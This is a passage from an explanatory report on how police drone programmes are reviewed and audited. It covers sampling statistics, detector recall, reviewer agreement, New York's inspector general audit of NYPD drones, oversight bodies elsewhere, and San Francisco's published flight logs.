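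After a real search, evaluators rarely know whether the missing person was in the images. In 2023, private teams looking for a hiker who had disappeared in Japan collected 98.9 GB of drone images and video. According to *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023), they found no sign of her, either by eye or with an image-search program. Researchers then tried three other methods, which picked out four images that might show signs of a person. The family later ended the private search. These results don't show how well the reviewers did, because they may have missed her or may have examined every image perfectly in an area where she had never been.

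In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024) asked 24 students to mark solar panels in aerial images. In every condition, the students missed panels more often than they marked something else as a panel, and they did worse where panels were scarce. Students with professional experience did not do significantly better. Police reviewers face a similar difficulty because most of what they look at is fine.

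People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes it as a critical problem in airport security and medical X-rays. A supervisor who has passed 200 drone flights in a row may miss a problem in the next one, much as a baggage screener who hasn't seen a gun all year may miss a gun.

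People miss some targets because they never look at the right part of the image. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that this explains 24% to 36% of missed targets in mammograms. In its experiments, people searched more accurately when they saw an image in segments, one after another. A police department could try the same with wide drone shots.

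### What do thirty clean flights prove?

Suppose a department flies 600 missions a month, with ten minutes of video each. Watching everything would take 100 hours, so a supervisor reviews 30 flights chosen at random, none of which has a fault.

Finding no faults in 30 flights does not rule out a substantial fault rate. If 5% of all flights were faulty, the chance of drawing 30 clean ones would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If 10% were faulty, it would still be about 4%. The supervisor can therefore be fairly confident only that the fault rate is below about 10%, or 60 flights a month. As a rule of thumb, after *n* clean flights the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*.

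Rare but serious faults are even easier to miss. Suppose a pilot filmed a former partner's home on six of the 600 flights. A random sample of 30 flights has about a 27% chance of including at least one of the six. To have a 95% chance, the supervisor would need to review 235 flights, almost two-fifths of the total.

The number of flights reviewed matters much more than the percentage. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of xBD, a large collection of satellite images of disaster damage, had experts check a random 4% of its labels. xBD covers more than 800,000 buildings, so 4% is over 30,000 labels, enough to estimate the error rate precisely. But 4% of 600 flights is only 24, which would give a much less precise estimate.

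A department can find more faults per hour of review by choosing suspicious flights: those with no matching call, those logged under a catch-all purpose, or those in which the drone followed someone for a long time. But the results won't show how common faults are across all flights, because the supervisor picked the ones most likely to have them. It is best to review some suspicious flights and some chosen at random, and to report the results separately.

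These calculations assume that a reviewer recognises every fault that appears on the screen. If the reviewer misses a third of them, 30 reports that record no faults are weaker evidence that faults are rare.

### How many people did the software miss?

The quickest way to review a detector is to check its alerts. Suppose the software examines 1,000 video clips and flags 50 as containing a person, and reviewers confirm 40 of those. The department can report that 80% of the alerts were correct, but it does not know how many people the software missed, because nobody has looked at the other 950 clips.

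To find out, reviewers could watch a random 95 of them. If two contain a person, then about 20 of the 950 probably do.

| | Person in the clip | No person in the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (50 clips) | 40 | 10 |
| Not flagged (950 clips, estimated) | 20 | 930 |

The software therefore found 40 of about 60 clips with people in them, a recall of about 67%. This is well below 80%, and the department could not have learned it from the alerts alone.

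The figure is also rough, because the sample contained only two misses. The true number of missed clips among the 950 could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 70, which would put recall between about 95% and 36%. Reviewers may also overlook people in the 95 clips. If they find only 68% of them, as the average searcher of rescue images does, the best estimate rises to 29 missed clips and recall falls to 58%.

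A detector can also fail almost completely without producing a single strange alert. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) trained three common types of detector on aerial search images taken in good daylight, and the detectors found between 75% and 89% of the people in those conditions. When the researchers darkened the test images to resemble a dim dusk, none of the detectors found anyone. They also ran one detector on 300 real drone photographs taken at dusk or night, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them.

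Darkness may not explain all of the failure on the real photographs. The detector was trained on staged rescue scenes, but the night photographs showed city streets. A police drone with a thermal camera should do better, and the researchers didn't test commercial police software. Their warning about review is still convincing, because when the detectors did find someone in a degraded image, the box was usually in the right place. A supervisor who opened only the alerts from a night flight would see few errors, or no alerts at all, and could easily conclude that the street had been empty.

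Glare from water was easier to notice because it raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655, enough that any reviewer would report a problem.

Reviewers should sample unflagged clips separately for day, night, rain and smoke, because a random sample dominated by sunny afternoons could produce a good average for software that is useless after dark. Height also matters. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) reports tests of a detector on people in real terrain. The detector found everyone when each pixel covered 1 to 1.5 centimetres of ground, but only 51% to 71% at 1.5 to 2 centimetres. A drone that flies a little higher than usual could therefore miss many more people.

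Once a sample reveals such a problem, someone needs to recheck earlier flights in the same conditions. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes an imagined disaster response in which software that assesses drone images drifts away from human judgements while still reporting high confidence. The system detects the drift, sends new images to a backup and queues the affected reports for human review. Luo and Leon-Garcia don't test whether this would catch real drift, but a police department could follow the same procedure by hand.

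### What does it mean when two reviewers agree?

A department might check its reviewers by having two of them judge the same 100 flights separately. Suppose this is the result:

| | Reviewer B passes the flight | Reviewer B fails the flight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A passes the flight | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Reviewer A fails the flight | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92 flights, which sounds excellent. But between them they failed ten flights, and they agreed on only two of those.

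Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Each reviewer here passes 94% of flights, so even if they decided at random at that rate, they would agree 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 88.7% of the time. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two reviewers agree only slightly more often than they would by guessing.

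Kappa can be low when faults are rare, even if reviewers usually agree. If both reviewers had passed half the flights, the same 92% agreement would have produced a kappa of 0.84. The whole table is therefore worth publishing, because it shows that the reviewers disagree about what a fault is. *A social context-aware graph-based multimodal attentive learning framework for disaster content classification* (2024) used kappa to measure agreement between people who sorted disaster-related posts, and found that they agreed less about images than about text.

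The best figures on disagreement over drone images come from teams that assess damage after disasters. In their 2026 study, Manzini and colleagues followed 74,128 building labels through three stages. First, 187 people, nearly all of them school students, classified the damage visible from above. Then a single reviewer checked each image and could approve, correct or reject the labels. Finally, a committee discussed and corrected the results. It changed 6.85% of the drone labels that the reviewer had approved, 14.05% of those from crewed aircraft and 20.86% of those from satellites.

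Most of those late changes were to labels the reviewer had not changed. When reviewers changed a label in the aircraft images, the committee accepted their version 83% of the time. The researchers couldn't calculate this rate for the drone images because nobody had saved the original labels before the reviewers corrected them. A police department would make the same mistake if its reviewers overwrote the software's alerts instead of recording their verdicts beside them.

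Manzini and colleagues call the changes revisions rather than errors because the committee could also be wrong. Different disasters and different students may explain part of the gap between drones and satellites. The pattern is still plausible, and it is a concern for police because most reviews end in approval, and a reviewer who approves a flight by doing nothing will probably make more mistakes than one who objects to something.

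Road labels showed similar disagreement. According to *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025), 130 people labelled 656 kilometres of road in drone images, and later spot checks changed the labels on 78.5 kilometres, or 12%.

Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong, because they are all looking at the same inadequate picture. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared damage labels for 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites had photographed after hurricanes. In checking the satellite labels, reviewers had rejected or edited 41.3% of the image tiles, and a committee had then changed 23.9% of the labels. After this review, two satellite views of the same building had different labels only 7.4% of the time, but the drone and satellite labels differed for at least 29% of buildings.

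The satellite labels were consistent partly because the committee looked at all the satellite views of a building together. More review of one kind of image may make its labels more consistent without bringing them closer to what is on the ground.

The paper cites the case of Lake Charles, Louisiana, where officials treated drone images as a substitute for inspecting buildings in person after Hurricane Laura in 2020. People labelled some of the damage wrongly, and houses that owners could have repaired were demolished. In police work, a reviewer checking whether a detection was right should start with what officers found when they arrived, which is the equivalent of an in-person inspection.

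### How can a department test its reviewers?

One way to test a reviewer is for a supervisor to add 20 recordings with known faults, such as a camera that lingers on a bedroom window, to the reviewer's usual batch. If the reviewer catches 15, the catch rate is about 75%. With only 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%, but most departments know far less than that about their reviewers. The catch rate also helps estimate how many faults occurred on real flights. If the same reviewer found six real faults that month, the best estimate of the true number is 6 ÷ 0.75, or eight.

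The planted cases have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the catch rate will be misleadingly high. The reviewer mustn't know which recordings are planted. Planting them may also make the reviewer more attentive, because faults become less rare.

To test a detector, a department can place people at known locations instead of planting recordings. Gotovac and colleagues used volunteers carrying GPS locators. In one evening, a police department could ask a few officers to stand in known places after dark, fly a drone over them, and count how many the software and the reviewer each find.

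Another test is to have two people review the same flights independently. Suppose the first finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 8 of them are the same. The second reviewer caught 8 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that the second reviewer catches about two-thirds of all faults. If 10 faults are two-thirds of the total, there were about 15. Together the reviewers found 14, so they probably missed one.

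This estimate is too optimistic if two reviewers miss the same faults, as the validators that check a plan before flight also can. For example, both reviewers would miss a fault if neither had been told that a particular use of the thermal camera needs a warrant.

The reviewers also need to work separately. Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues found that a majority vote among people who had marked the images independently was better than having each person check the previous one's work. For *LADI v2* (2024), a collection of disaster images, three trained volunteers from the Civil Air Patrol voted independently on each image, and the majority decided when they disagreed. Having three people review every police flight would be expensive, but a department could do it for a small sample and for any flight that led to an arrest.

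Blind re-review takes less work than planting cases. The same reviewer judges a few old flights again some weeks later, without seeing the earlier verdicts. If the verdicts change, either the policy is too vague or the reviewer is inconsistent. Matching verdicts may still be wrong, because a reviewer can make the same mistake twice, so this test is a useful addition to planted cases but can't replace them.

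None of the police policies above requires any of these tests.

### Can software audit the flights?

Police departments that fly hundreds of drone missions a month will want software to do some of the reviewing, and companies have begun to sell such software for other kinds of surveillance. Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate cameras and drones to police, launched its Audit Assistance tool in April 2026, as reported in Georgia CEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026). The tool looks for abnormal activity and reports it to the department's administrators, according to Flock Safety's *Flock guardrails address LPR privacy concerns and police transparency*.

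The published examples involve officers' searches of licence-plate records, not drone flights. A version for drones could look for patterns such as repeated flights to one address or a pilot whose logs never match a call.

Flock announced in August that every police customer would have to adopt its Audit Assistance tool by the end of 2026. That same week, the sheriff's office in Bibb County, Georgia, arrested three former deputies accused of using Flock's license plate cameras to track people they had personal relationships with. The sheriff credited Audit Assistance with uncovering the misuse (Kantra, 2026, *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras*). A Flock Safety press release, *Flock's Audit Assistance Surfaces License Plate Reader Misuse in Albany, Georgia*, describes a second case, in which five officers were arrested.

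These cases are good evidence that the tool can find misuse that supervisors had overlooked. But like the 40 confirmed clips in the earlier example, they don't show how much misuse the tool missed, or how many legitimate searches it flagged for each improper one. Some misuse is also much easier to find than the rest. KTNV mentions a former Milwaukee officer who, according to court documents, searched for a romantic partner's location 124 times. Almost any program that counts searches should flag that. It is much harder to detect an officer who looks up a former partner once and enters a plausible case number.

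Flock's previous attempt to police searches was a filter, introduced in 2025, that was supposed to block searches for forbidden reasons. ACLU's *Despite new updates Flock's creepy cameras remain major civil liberties threat* says that officers could get past it by typing "investigation" or "hehehe" as the reason. The ACLU campaigns against these cameras, but a filter that accepts such answers is hard to defend. Flock later replaced the text box with a menu, which, as the ACLU points out, gave officers a list of acceptable answers whether or not they were true. A drone log that relies on a menu of purposes would have the same weakness.

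The new tool is probably better, because it examines what officers do as well as the reasons they give. Flock could measure how much better by letting outside researchers add known misuse to a copy of a department's records and count how much the tool finds. Until someone does this, a city council should treat the tool as a promising way to choose which records a person reviews first, and keep the random sample.

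Flock designs the software that flags abnormal activity, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its products are safe to buy. The alerts go to administrators inside the department, who may ignore them or be misusing the system themselves. Sending a copy of each alert to someone outside the department would help if that person can also see the records behind it.

Software that looks for unusual behaviour can also miss a fault that everybody shares. By 2023, New York police were logging about six of every seven operational drone flights under a clause meant for exceptions. A tool trained on those logs might well have classed that practice as normal and flagged the flights that weren't logged under the clause.

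## Who audits a police drone programme, and can the auditor see the records?

A police department can plant test recordings, review random flights and buy software that flags unusual ones, and then do nothing about the results. The supervisor who reads them may have approved the flights or may want the programme to grow. An auditor from outside the unit that evaluates the flights is supposed to notice when the department fails to act. In New York, an inspector general for the police has that job.

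Auditors also make mistakes, and some become too friendly with the people they audit. Anyone a city hired to check the auditor would have the same weaknesses, as would anyone hired to check that person.

### Who checks the auditor?

The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this regress in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* He suggested that one way to end it is to find people who will enforce the rules without being made to. For police drones, that might be a civil liberties group or a resident next to a drone dock.

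Another answer is to have several bodies check the police and one another. Colin Scott's *Accountability in the Regulatory State* (2000) points out that when a public body answers to several others at once, one of them may catch what another misses. In New York, the inspector general, the city council, the courts and the press can all examine police drone flights and criticise one another. If three bodies each had an independent 30% chance of noticing a problem, the chance of at least one noticing it would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But if all three rely on the same flight records and the police withhold them, they may all miss the problem.

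A city council could also test the auditor with planted faults, as a department can test its reviewers. The council wouldn't need better judgement than the auditor, because it would already know which flights were faulty. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), by the economist David Rahman, showed that an employer can keep a monitor honest by secretly asking a worker to slack off now and then, and rewarding the monitor for reporting it.

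To be effective, an auditor needs the flight records, staff to read them and enough technical knowledge to understand them. The police shouldn't be able to appoint or dismiss the auditor, and someone must be able to make the police change what they do. The Brennan Center's *Reviving the NYPD Inspector General* (2023) argued that New York's auditor needed more resources, access and autonomy, and a 2024 audit of police drones supported this argument.

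### What does New York's auditor have to do?

New York's POST Act requires the NYPD to cover ten subjects in its published policies on surveillance technology, including what the technology can do, the rules for using it, how long the department keeps the data and how the department audits itself. If the department adds a capability or finds a new use for the technology, it must publish an addendum.

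The Act also requires DOI to audit these policies every year. DOI must assess whether the police follow them, describe any known or reasonably suspected violations, and publish any recommendations for revising the policies. DOI's office of the inspector general for the police does this work. That office studies the police department's policies and practices, and usually refers complaints about individual encounters with officers to the Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB).

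This kind of audit depends on how specific the policy is. In its first POST Act report, in November 2022, the office found that most of the policies were generic and similarly worded, which made it harder to assess whether the police complied with them. The drone policy was more specific about who could fly and who had to approve a flight, so the office could compare it with what the police did.

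### What did the drone audit find?

Under the policy in force in 2024, the department's Technical Assistance Response Unit (TARU) still flew every drone, at a senior officer's request.

The December 2024 audit found that five other parts of the department had run their own drone programmes without TARU's involvement: the Transit Bureau, the Counterterrorism Division, the Highway Unit's collision team, the Emergency Services Unit and the Chief of Department's office. The Transit Bureau's team decided for itself when and where to look for people riding on top of trains. Pilots in the DFR programme monitored emergency calls and could launch without a request.

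The reporting line also differed from the policy, under which the head of the drone programme answered directly to the Chief of Department. In August 2024, the police merged TARU's drones, the Transit Bureau's drones and the DFR programme into a new Drone Team, whose commander reported to the deputy commissioner of operations. That deputy commissioner had announced the beach patrols and promoted the DFR programme to Congress, so a commander with doubts about the programme had to raise them with one of its most prominent supporters.

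The police had also failed to disclose much of what their drones could do. According to DOI, the department's six Nightingale drones could patrol a set route, recharge themselves and take off in response to an alarm, all without a pilot's intervention. Some of its DJI drones could lock their cameras onto a person or vehicle and follow it. The policy also left out night vision, 3D mapping, two-way audio and a window-breaking attachment. DOI found no record that the police were using the autonomous features, but the department planned autonomous flights for the DFR programme.

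The auditors learned much of this from manufacturers' manuals, brochures and websites, and from purchasing records, none of which would show where a drone flew or whom it filmed. One grant agreement indicated that the police had acquired four drones from Lockheed Martin and FLIR, but neither manufacturer appeared on the department's list of 98 aircraft. DOI could not tell whether the police still had the four drones.

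### Which records were missing?

On 21 May 2024, the inspector general's office asked the NYPD for a list of its drones and their manuals, all its deployment records since the programme began, its current FAA waivers and its pilots' certificates. The department supplied part of this on 13 December, nearly seven months later and five days before DOI published the audit. The deployment records covered only the Transit Bureau, and one of the three waivers was still missing.

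DOI therefore reported that it could not carry out the first task the POST Act gives it, which is to assess whether the department's drone operations complied with the policy. The auditors knew that the police had broken some of the rules, partly because officials had described their practices in meetings, but they couldn't tell how often this happened or what else had gone wrong.

The few records that did arrive included 43 requests to the FAA for urgent flight permission between January and May 2024. Transit Bureau staff had prepared and submitted them, although the policy assigned that task to TARU. The Transit Bureau is the only unit whose records are available, and its breach of the policy gives an auditor good reason to look at the other units.

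Those other records would have covered most deployments. The DFR programme made 1,715 of the 2,871 deployments that the police published for the first nine months of 2024, or about 60%. The auditors had no deployment records for any of them, though the programme began only in July, after the office had sent its request. The published totals included hundreds of flights under the catch-all clause but did not show who had approved them, so they could not replace the missing records.

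The head of DOI was less concerned. In *Testimony of DOI Commissioner Jocelyn E. Strauber regarding the OIG-NYPD*, Strauber (2025) told the city council that access to police records had improved markedly over more than two years. The police now assigned a lawyer to each request, and DOI could raise delays with senior officials. Strauber described the drone records as a rare exception that had not prevented a comprehensive report on other aspects of the programme.

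Strauber may well be right that most requests succeed. In April 2026, DOI reported that the police had given it everything it asked for in the five investigations it listed as open. But the drone records mattered more than most, because without them the auditors couldn't check any DFR flight against the policy.

The office can issue subpoenas, according to Amsterdam News (2025), but Strauber did not mention them among the remedies for slow responses. This reluctance is understandable. The inspector general is independent of the police department but much less independent of City Hall. The mayor appoints both the DOI commissioner and the police commissioner, so a subpoena would publicly set one mayoral appointee against another. Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, had also promoted drones.

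The City Charter now makes refusals slightly more visible. DOI must report each year how many times the police did not give it information, but only for investigations that have closed or have been open for more than three years. The count wouldn't include a refusal to provide flight records for an investigation that had been open for 18 months.

It would be better if the auditor didn't have to ask for records. The NYPD could let the auditor read the deployment form for every mission and choose a random sample without telling the drone unit which flights it had picked. The police could reasonably withhold details of a live investigation, but the auditor could still see that a flight had taken place and ask why its details were missing.

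### What happened to the ten recommendations?

The audit made ten recommendations, and NYPD (2025) accepted all of them in a letter on 20 March 2025. The department published its new drone policy on 4 February 2026, and DOI rated the changes in April 2026.

| What DOI wanted in the policy | What the 2026 policy contains | DOI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Units outside TARU fly and supervise drones, independently of TARU | Other trained staff may fly; nothing about independence | Partly implemented |
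| 2. How approval, supervision and reporting work | Steps for approval; no reporting structure | Partly implemented |
| 3. All operators need an FAA pilot certificate | Included | Implemented |
| 4. All the capabilities of the fleet | Drone models and many features, including tracking; no mention of night vision | Implemented |
| 5. A reference to the thermal-camera policy | A footnote | Implemented |
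| 6. Drones flown through goggles need a visual observer, unless the FAA waives this | Included | Implemented |
| 7. Which units keep the data, and under what rules | A storage period; no units named | Partly implemented |
| 8. Flight logs are automated | Included | Implemented |
| 9. Health and safety risks | Crashes, injuries and battery fires | Implemented |
| 10. Potential unequal effects on protected groups | A statement that the police do not believe there are any | Implemented |

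The three unfinished recommendations are about who is responsible for the flights and the data. The NYPD's new policy does not mention the Drone Team, which conducted most of the department's drone operations in late 2024. It gives the decision on non-emergency flights to an executive in TARU. The policy does not make clear whether the police moved that authority back to TARU or whether it still describes an arrangement that the auditors had found to be out of date.

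In its first recommendation, DOI asked NYPD to state that all drone operations ran independently of TARU. NYPD accepted the recommendation in its letter and agreed to state that people outside TARU flew drones and supervised flights, but left out the part about independence. More than a year later, DOI rated the recommendation "partly implemented", citing that omission.

Some of the other ratings look generous. The policy's entry for the Nightingale drone lists its speed, cameras and video streaming, but not its ability to take off by itself in response to an alarm. For a department interested in automatic launch, that is probably the most important thing to disclose. DOI had also asked for the potential harms from unequal effects. NYPD replied that its safeguards prevented them, but gave no figures on where the drones fly or whom they film.

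The police also removed their draft's statement that the drones did not use artificial intelligence or machine learning. They explained that a public comment had pointed out the lack of standard definitions for those terms. They were right to remove it, since the same policy allows drones to use object recognition to track a person. But defining the terms would have been more useful to the public.

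Another change was much larger than the ratings suggest. The police used to keep drone video for 30 days unless they needed it for a legal purpose, and now they keep it for 39 months. The longer period helps an auditor, because video from May would still exist when the police answered a request in December. It also intrudes much more on people who happened to be under the drone. DOI's note on data retention covers only which units hold the video.

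All ten of the auditor's recommendations were to update the policy. The auditor did not recommend that the police fly differently or hand over the missing records, so when policy and practice disagreed, the police could satisfy the auditor by rewriting the policy.

This is partly how the POST Act works. It is a disclosure law, and accurate disclosure matters because residents can't object to drones that track people if they don't know about them. But DOI rated the new policy by reading it, and even an accurate description of the approval process doesn't show that pilots later followed it.

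In a May 2024 audit of other technologies, the office had gone further and recommended that NYPD add ways to monitor whether it used each technology as its policy described. NYPD rejected the recommendation, and DOI still listed it as rejected in April 2026. Accepting it would have given later auditors evidence of what NYPD did, which is more useful than further corrections to the wording of the policies.

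DOI says the police have fully implemented 159 of the 275 recommendations it has made to them since 2015, or about 58%. The rate for the drone audit was higher, at seven out of ten. But that rate counts every recommendation equally, whether it concerns a footnote about thermal cameras or an explanation of who is in charge.

### How many people does the auditor have?

The inspector general's office had a budget for 43 staff in 2014 and employed 37 at its peak in 2017, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Mayor Adams* (2025). It had 19 in 2022 and three in August 2025. Meanwhile, police drone deployments rose from 136 in 2022 to 2,871 in the first nine months of 2024.

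Strauber told the council that the office had remained productive, with four reports in 2023 and four in 2024. The comptroller counted only one for 2024 because that count excluded reports required by law. The office's four reports that year were an annual summary, two POST Act audits and an investigation it chose to conduct into a police unit called the Community Response Team. An office that spends most of its time on required reports has little time left to pursue missing flight records.

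The office has since recovered a little. Streetsblog's *Mayor Mamdani Has Not Staffed Up NYPD Oversight Office* (2026) reported in May that the office had ten staff, money to hire two more and a target of 15. Even with 15, it would have one employee for every 2,400 police officers, compared with one for every 667 in Chicago. A source told Streetsblog that the office had five open investigations in April, down from about two dozen in the past.

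Its inspector general, Jeanene Barrett, had also resigned in December 2025, and an acting inspector general was still in charge in April 2026. The city council had considered a bill that would give DOI 90 days to fill such a vacancy, but Strauber had called that deadline unrealistic because hiring was so slow. DOI told Streetsblog that it had needed to wait for a new commissioner to choose Barrett's successor.

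DOI seems to have done less of the required auditing. It lists two investigative reports for 2025, one on the police's use of social media and one on their gang database. The gang database report examined the POST Act policy for that database, but neither report audited surveillance technology in general or followed up on the missing drone records.

Some of this may be changing. DOI has a new commissioner, Nadia Shihata, according to its *Inspector General for the NYPD* page. *Mamdani orders NYPD to review use-of-force practices, increase transparency* (Donaldson, 2026) reported in October that Mayor Zohran Mamdani's police reforms aimed to add staff to the department's "oversight agency". This could mean the CCRB, since the same reforms deal with misconduct charges against officers. If so, the extra staff would do little for drone audits.

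The comptroller wanted the inspector general's office to have protected funding, as the CCRB does. The City Charter sets the CCRB's staff at 0.65% of the number of uniformed police. Streetsblog's ratio implies about 36,000 officers, so 0.1% would give the inspector general 36 people, almost as many as in 2017. A similar formula would make it harder for a mayor to weaken the auditor by cutting its budget. But it wouldn't fill vacant posts. In July 2025 the office had a budget for 20 people and employed five.

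A larger staff could also include different kinds of experts. A senior policy analyst prepared the drone audit with another analyst and a former intern, under the guidance of the inspector general and other senior staff. They were good at finding contradictions between documents. Testing whether the tracking software follows the right person would take an engineer, and the POST Act doesn't require such a test.

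### Do auditors elsewhere have more power?

Unlike New York's inspector general, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, can order the police to stop using drones. During the 2020 lockdown, French police used camera drones to check whether people were following the rules. The CNIL questioned the Interior Ministry and carried out inspections. The ministry pointed to software that blurred people in the video, but the CNIL found that the drones transmitted the images before the software blurred them, and that the police could turn the blurring off.

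In January 2021, the CNIL ordered the ministry to stop flying camera drones until the law allowed it. The CNIL couldn't fine the state, but its order was much stronger than a recommendation to update a policy. Parliament passed a law on police drones in 2022, and the government issued the rules for using them in 2023.

The CNIL didn't need complete flight logs to reach its decision, because the police had no adequate legal basis for any of the flights. Now that a law permits some flights and forbids others, an auditor has to find out which kind the police are making. The power to stop a programme is still useful, but the auditor needs records to know when to use it.

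The UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner has much less power. Under a 2012 law, the commissioner encourages police in England and Wales to follow a code of practice on surveillance cameras, including those on drones, and reports on how well the code is working. The law gives the commissioner no power to inspect a police force's cameras or enforce the code. An expert commissioner can still give good advice, and a force that wants to do well will probably take it, but any force can decline to answer the commissioner's questions, even if it has something to hide.

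Frontex, the EU's border agency, flies planes and drones over the Mediterranean to look for migrants' boats. Its auditor, the fundamental rights officer, has unusually strong rights on paper. A 2019 EU regulation says the officer must be independent and have access to all information about fundamental rights in the agency's work. The regulation also required Frontex to hire at least 40 monitors by December 2020 to help the officer.

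Frontex missed that deadline. In 2022, the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, found that managers had kept the fundamental rights officer from seeing information about serious incidents. The officer had a legal right to the records but still depended on the agency's managers to provide them. OLAF had searched managers' offices and questioned staff, which the officer could not have done alone. This is a good reason to have more than one body check an agency, especially if they have different ways of getting information.

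OLAF also examined why Frontex had moved a surveillance plane away from the Aegean Sea in 2020, after the agency had filmed Greek vessels towing migrants back towards Turkish waters. OLAF concluded that managers wanted to avoid witnessing more such incidents. Frontex had said it needed the plane elsewhere.

Even all of the plane's later recordings would not have revealed this, because the plane was no longer there. A police department could avoid scrutiny in the same way by calling a drone back just before a violent arrest. An auditor therefore needs to see which flights the police refused, cancelled or cut short, and who made each decision. The NYPD's published figures count only the drones it deployed.

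## What can the public, the press and the courts find out?

Residents and reporters can find out less than auditors about how police use drones. New York's inspector general could demand the flight records but never received most of them. Everyone else relies on what a department publishes or releases on request, what comes out in court, and sometimes accidental leaks.

San Francisco is a good example of how much people can learn from these sources, because its police publish an entry for most drone flights, and reporters, lawyers and privacy groups have studied the entries closely.

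### What San Francisco's flight log contains

The San Francisco Police Department (SFPD) has logged its flights since May 2024. According to SFPD's description of the data, the pilot writes each entry before the end of the shift, and the programme manager approves the entries before the department publishes them each month. To protect privacy, the department gives only the nearest intersection or block and leaves out incidents involving juveniles. A flight in another city appears as "Out of SF" or "Unknown".

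The log SFPD (2025) published for July 2025 gives only the date, case number, duration, location and reason for each flight. On 2 July, for example, one drone spent 39 minutes on a vandalism case and another spent eight minutes on a person in distress in the water. An outsider can count and map flights from the log, and can look up many of the case numbers in the city's separate records of emergency calls. But the log doesn't show what the camera filmed, whether the drone followed anyone or what officers found.

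In September 2025, the department replaced the written reasons with four codes: criminal investigation, training or test, major or critical incident, and fire or mutual aid. A flight to a vandalism case can now have the same code as a flight to a shooting. Where an entry includes a separate description of the call, it restores some of the lost detail. AH Datalytics' *San Francisco Police Department, CA*, which republishes the log, lists 7,481 flights up to the end of June 2026. About 73% have a description and 88% have a case number. Some of the missing case numbers are harmless, since a training flight has no case to cite.

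In November 2026, Bultman (2026), in *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns*, reported in the San Francisco Public Press that the flight records contained vague and missing data. Several entries that AH Datalytics republishes are hard to interpret:

- On 11 April 2026, a drone flew over Chinatown for 18 minutes. The code is "Criminal Investigation" and the description is "DEMO / PROTEST". Police may have been investigating a crime at a protest, or they may have been watching the protest.
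- On 18 May, two flights to a fight had the same case number but took place in different neighbourhoods. A drone may have followed someone, or somebody may have typed the wrong number.
- On 23 May, a drone flew to a report of a missing juvenile, a kind of incident that the department says it excludes. Outsiders therefore can't tell which flights the department leaves out, or how many.

San Francisco's log also has no take-off times, which makes flights over protests harder to study. In Los Angeles, the software engineer John Wiseman examined the police's DFR programme using public flight data and found at least 31 flights over an anti-ICE demonstration in January and 32 over a "No Kings" rally in March, according to IBTimes UK's *LAPD Drone Flight Data Reveals Secret Spying On Anti-Trump And Anti-ICE Protests*. San Francisco's log would have let him identify flights near a march on the same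 day, but not tell whether they took place during it.

Chula Vista's records are much more detailed than San Francisco's, which give only one intersection per flight. Reason's *Police Flew Drones Over One California City Nearly 20,000 Times* describes how WIRED analysed nearly 10,000 flights using more than 22.3 million coordinates, or over 2,000 per flight. A reporter can use such data to see which homes a drone passed on its way to a call. San Francisco's records reveal less about the people who called the police, but they also don't show where the drone went.

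### From six drones to 600 flights a month

San Francisco voters approved police drones in March 2024 by passing Proposition E with 54% of the vote. The measure let police use drones in active criminal investigations and alongside or instead of car chases. It also exempted drones from the city's usual rules on surveillance technology.

Police bought six drones that May for about $35,000 and began flying them the same month. California's AB 481 required approval from the city's Board of Supervisors first, but the supervisors didn't pass the necessary ordinance until September, according to Gazetteer SF's *SFPD quietly deployed drones at Outside Lands* (2024).

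Gazetteer SF also found flights logged under "command authorized special event". The log didn't name the events, but the dates and places matched San Francisco Pride and the Outside Lands music festival, among others. When the reporter asked why drones were there, a police spokesperson pointed to the department's drone web page. The policies on that page neither allowed nor banned flights over major events.

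The label "special event" was vague, but it gave the reporter something to look up. The four current codes make flights easier to count, but none is for special events. A flight over a festival would now have to go under another code, which makes unusual flights like it harder to find.

Lipton and Hussain (2026) report in *La EFF a la Policía de San Francisco* about 350 drone deployments in 2024, more than 1,100 from January to August 2025, and more than 3,500 in the first five months of 2026. Melendez and Myers (2026) found in *A look at SFPD's new drone program* that monthly flights had passed 600 by February 2026. The flights were concentrated in the Mission, South of Market and the Tenderloin, and stolen vehicles were the most common reason.

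Police say the drones help them catch suspects and reduce crime. Melendez and Myers watched an operator follow a reportedly stolen minivan until it parked and undercover officers moved in. In KTVU's *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program* (2026), an SFPD officer says crime fell 25% last year and another 20% so far this year, and he gives the drones much of the credit. The minivan case illustrates how drones can help, but the fall in crime is weak evidence that they reduce it, because police were also using licence-plate readers and other cameras. The log has no column for outcomes, so outsiders can't compare arrests on calls with and without a drone.

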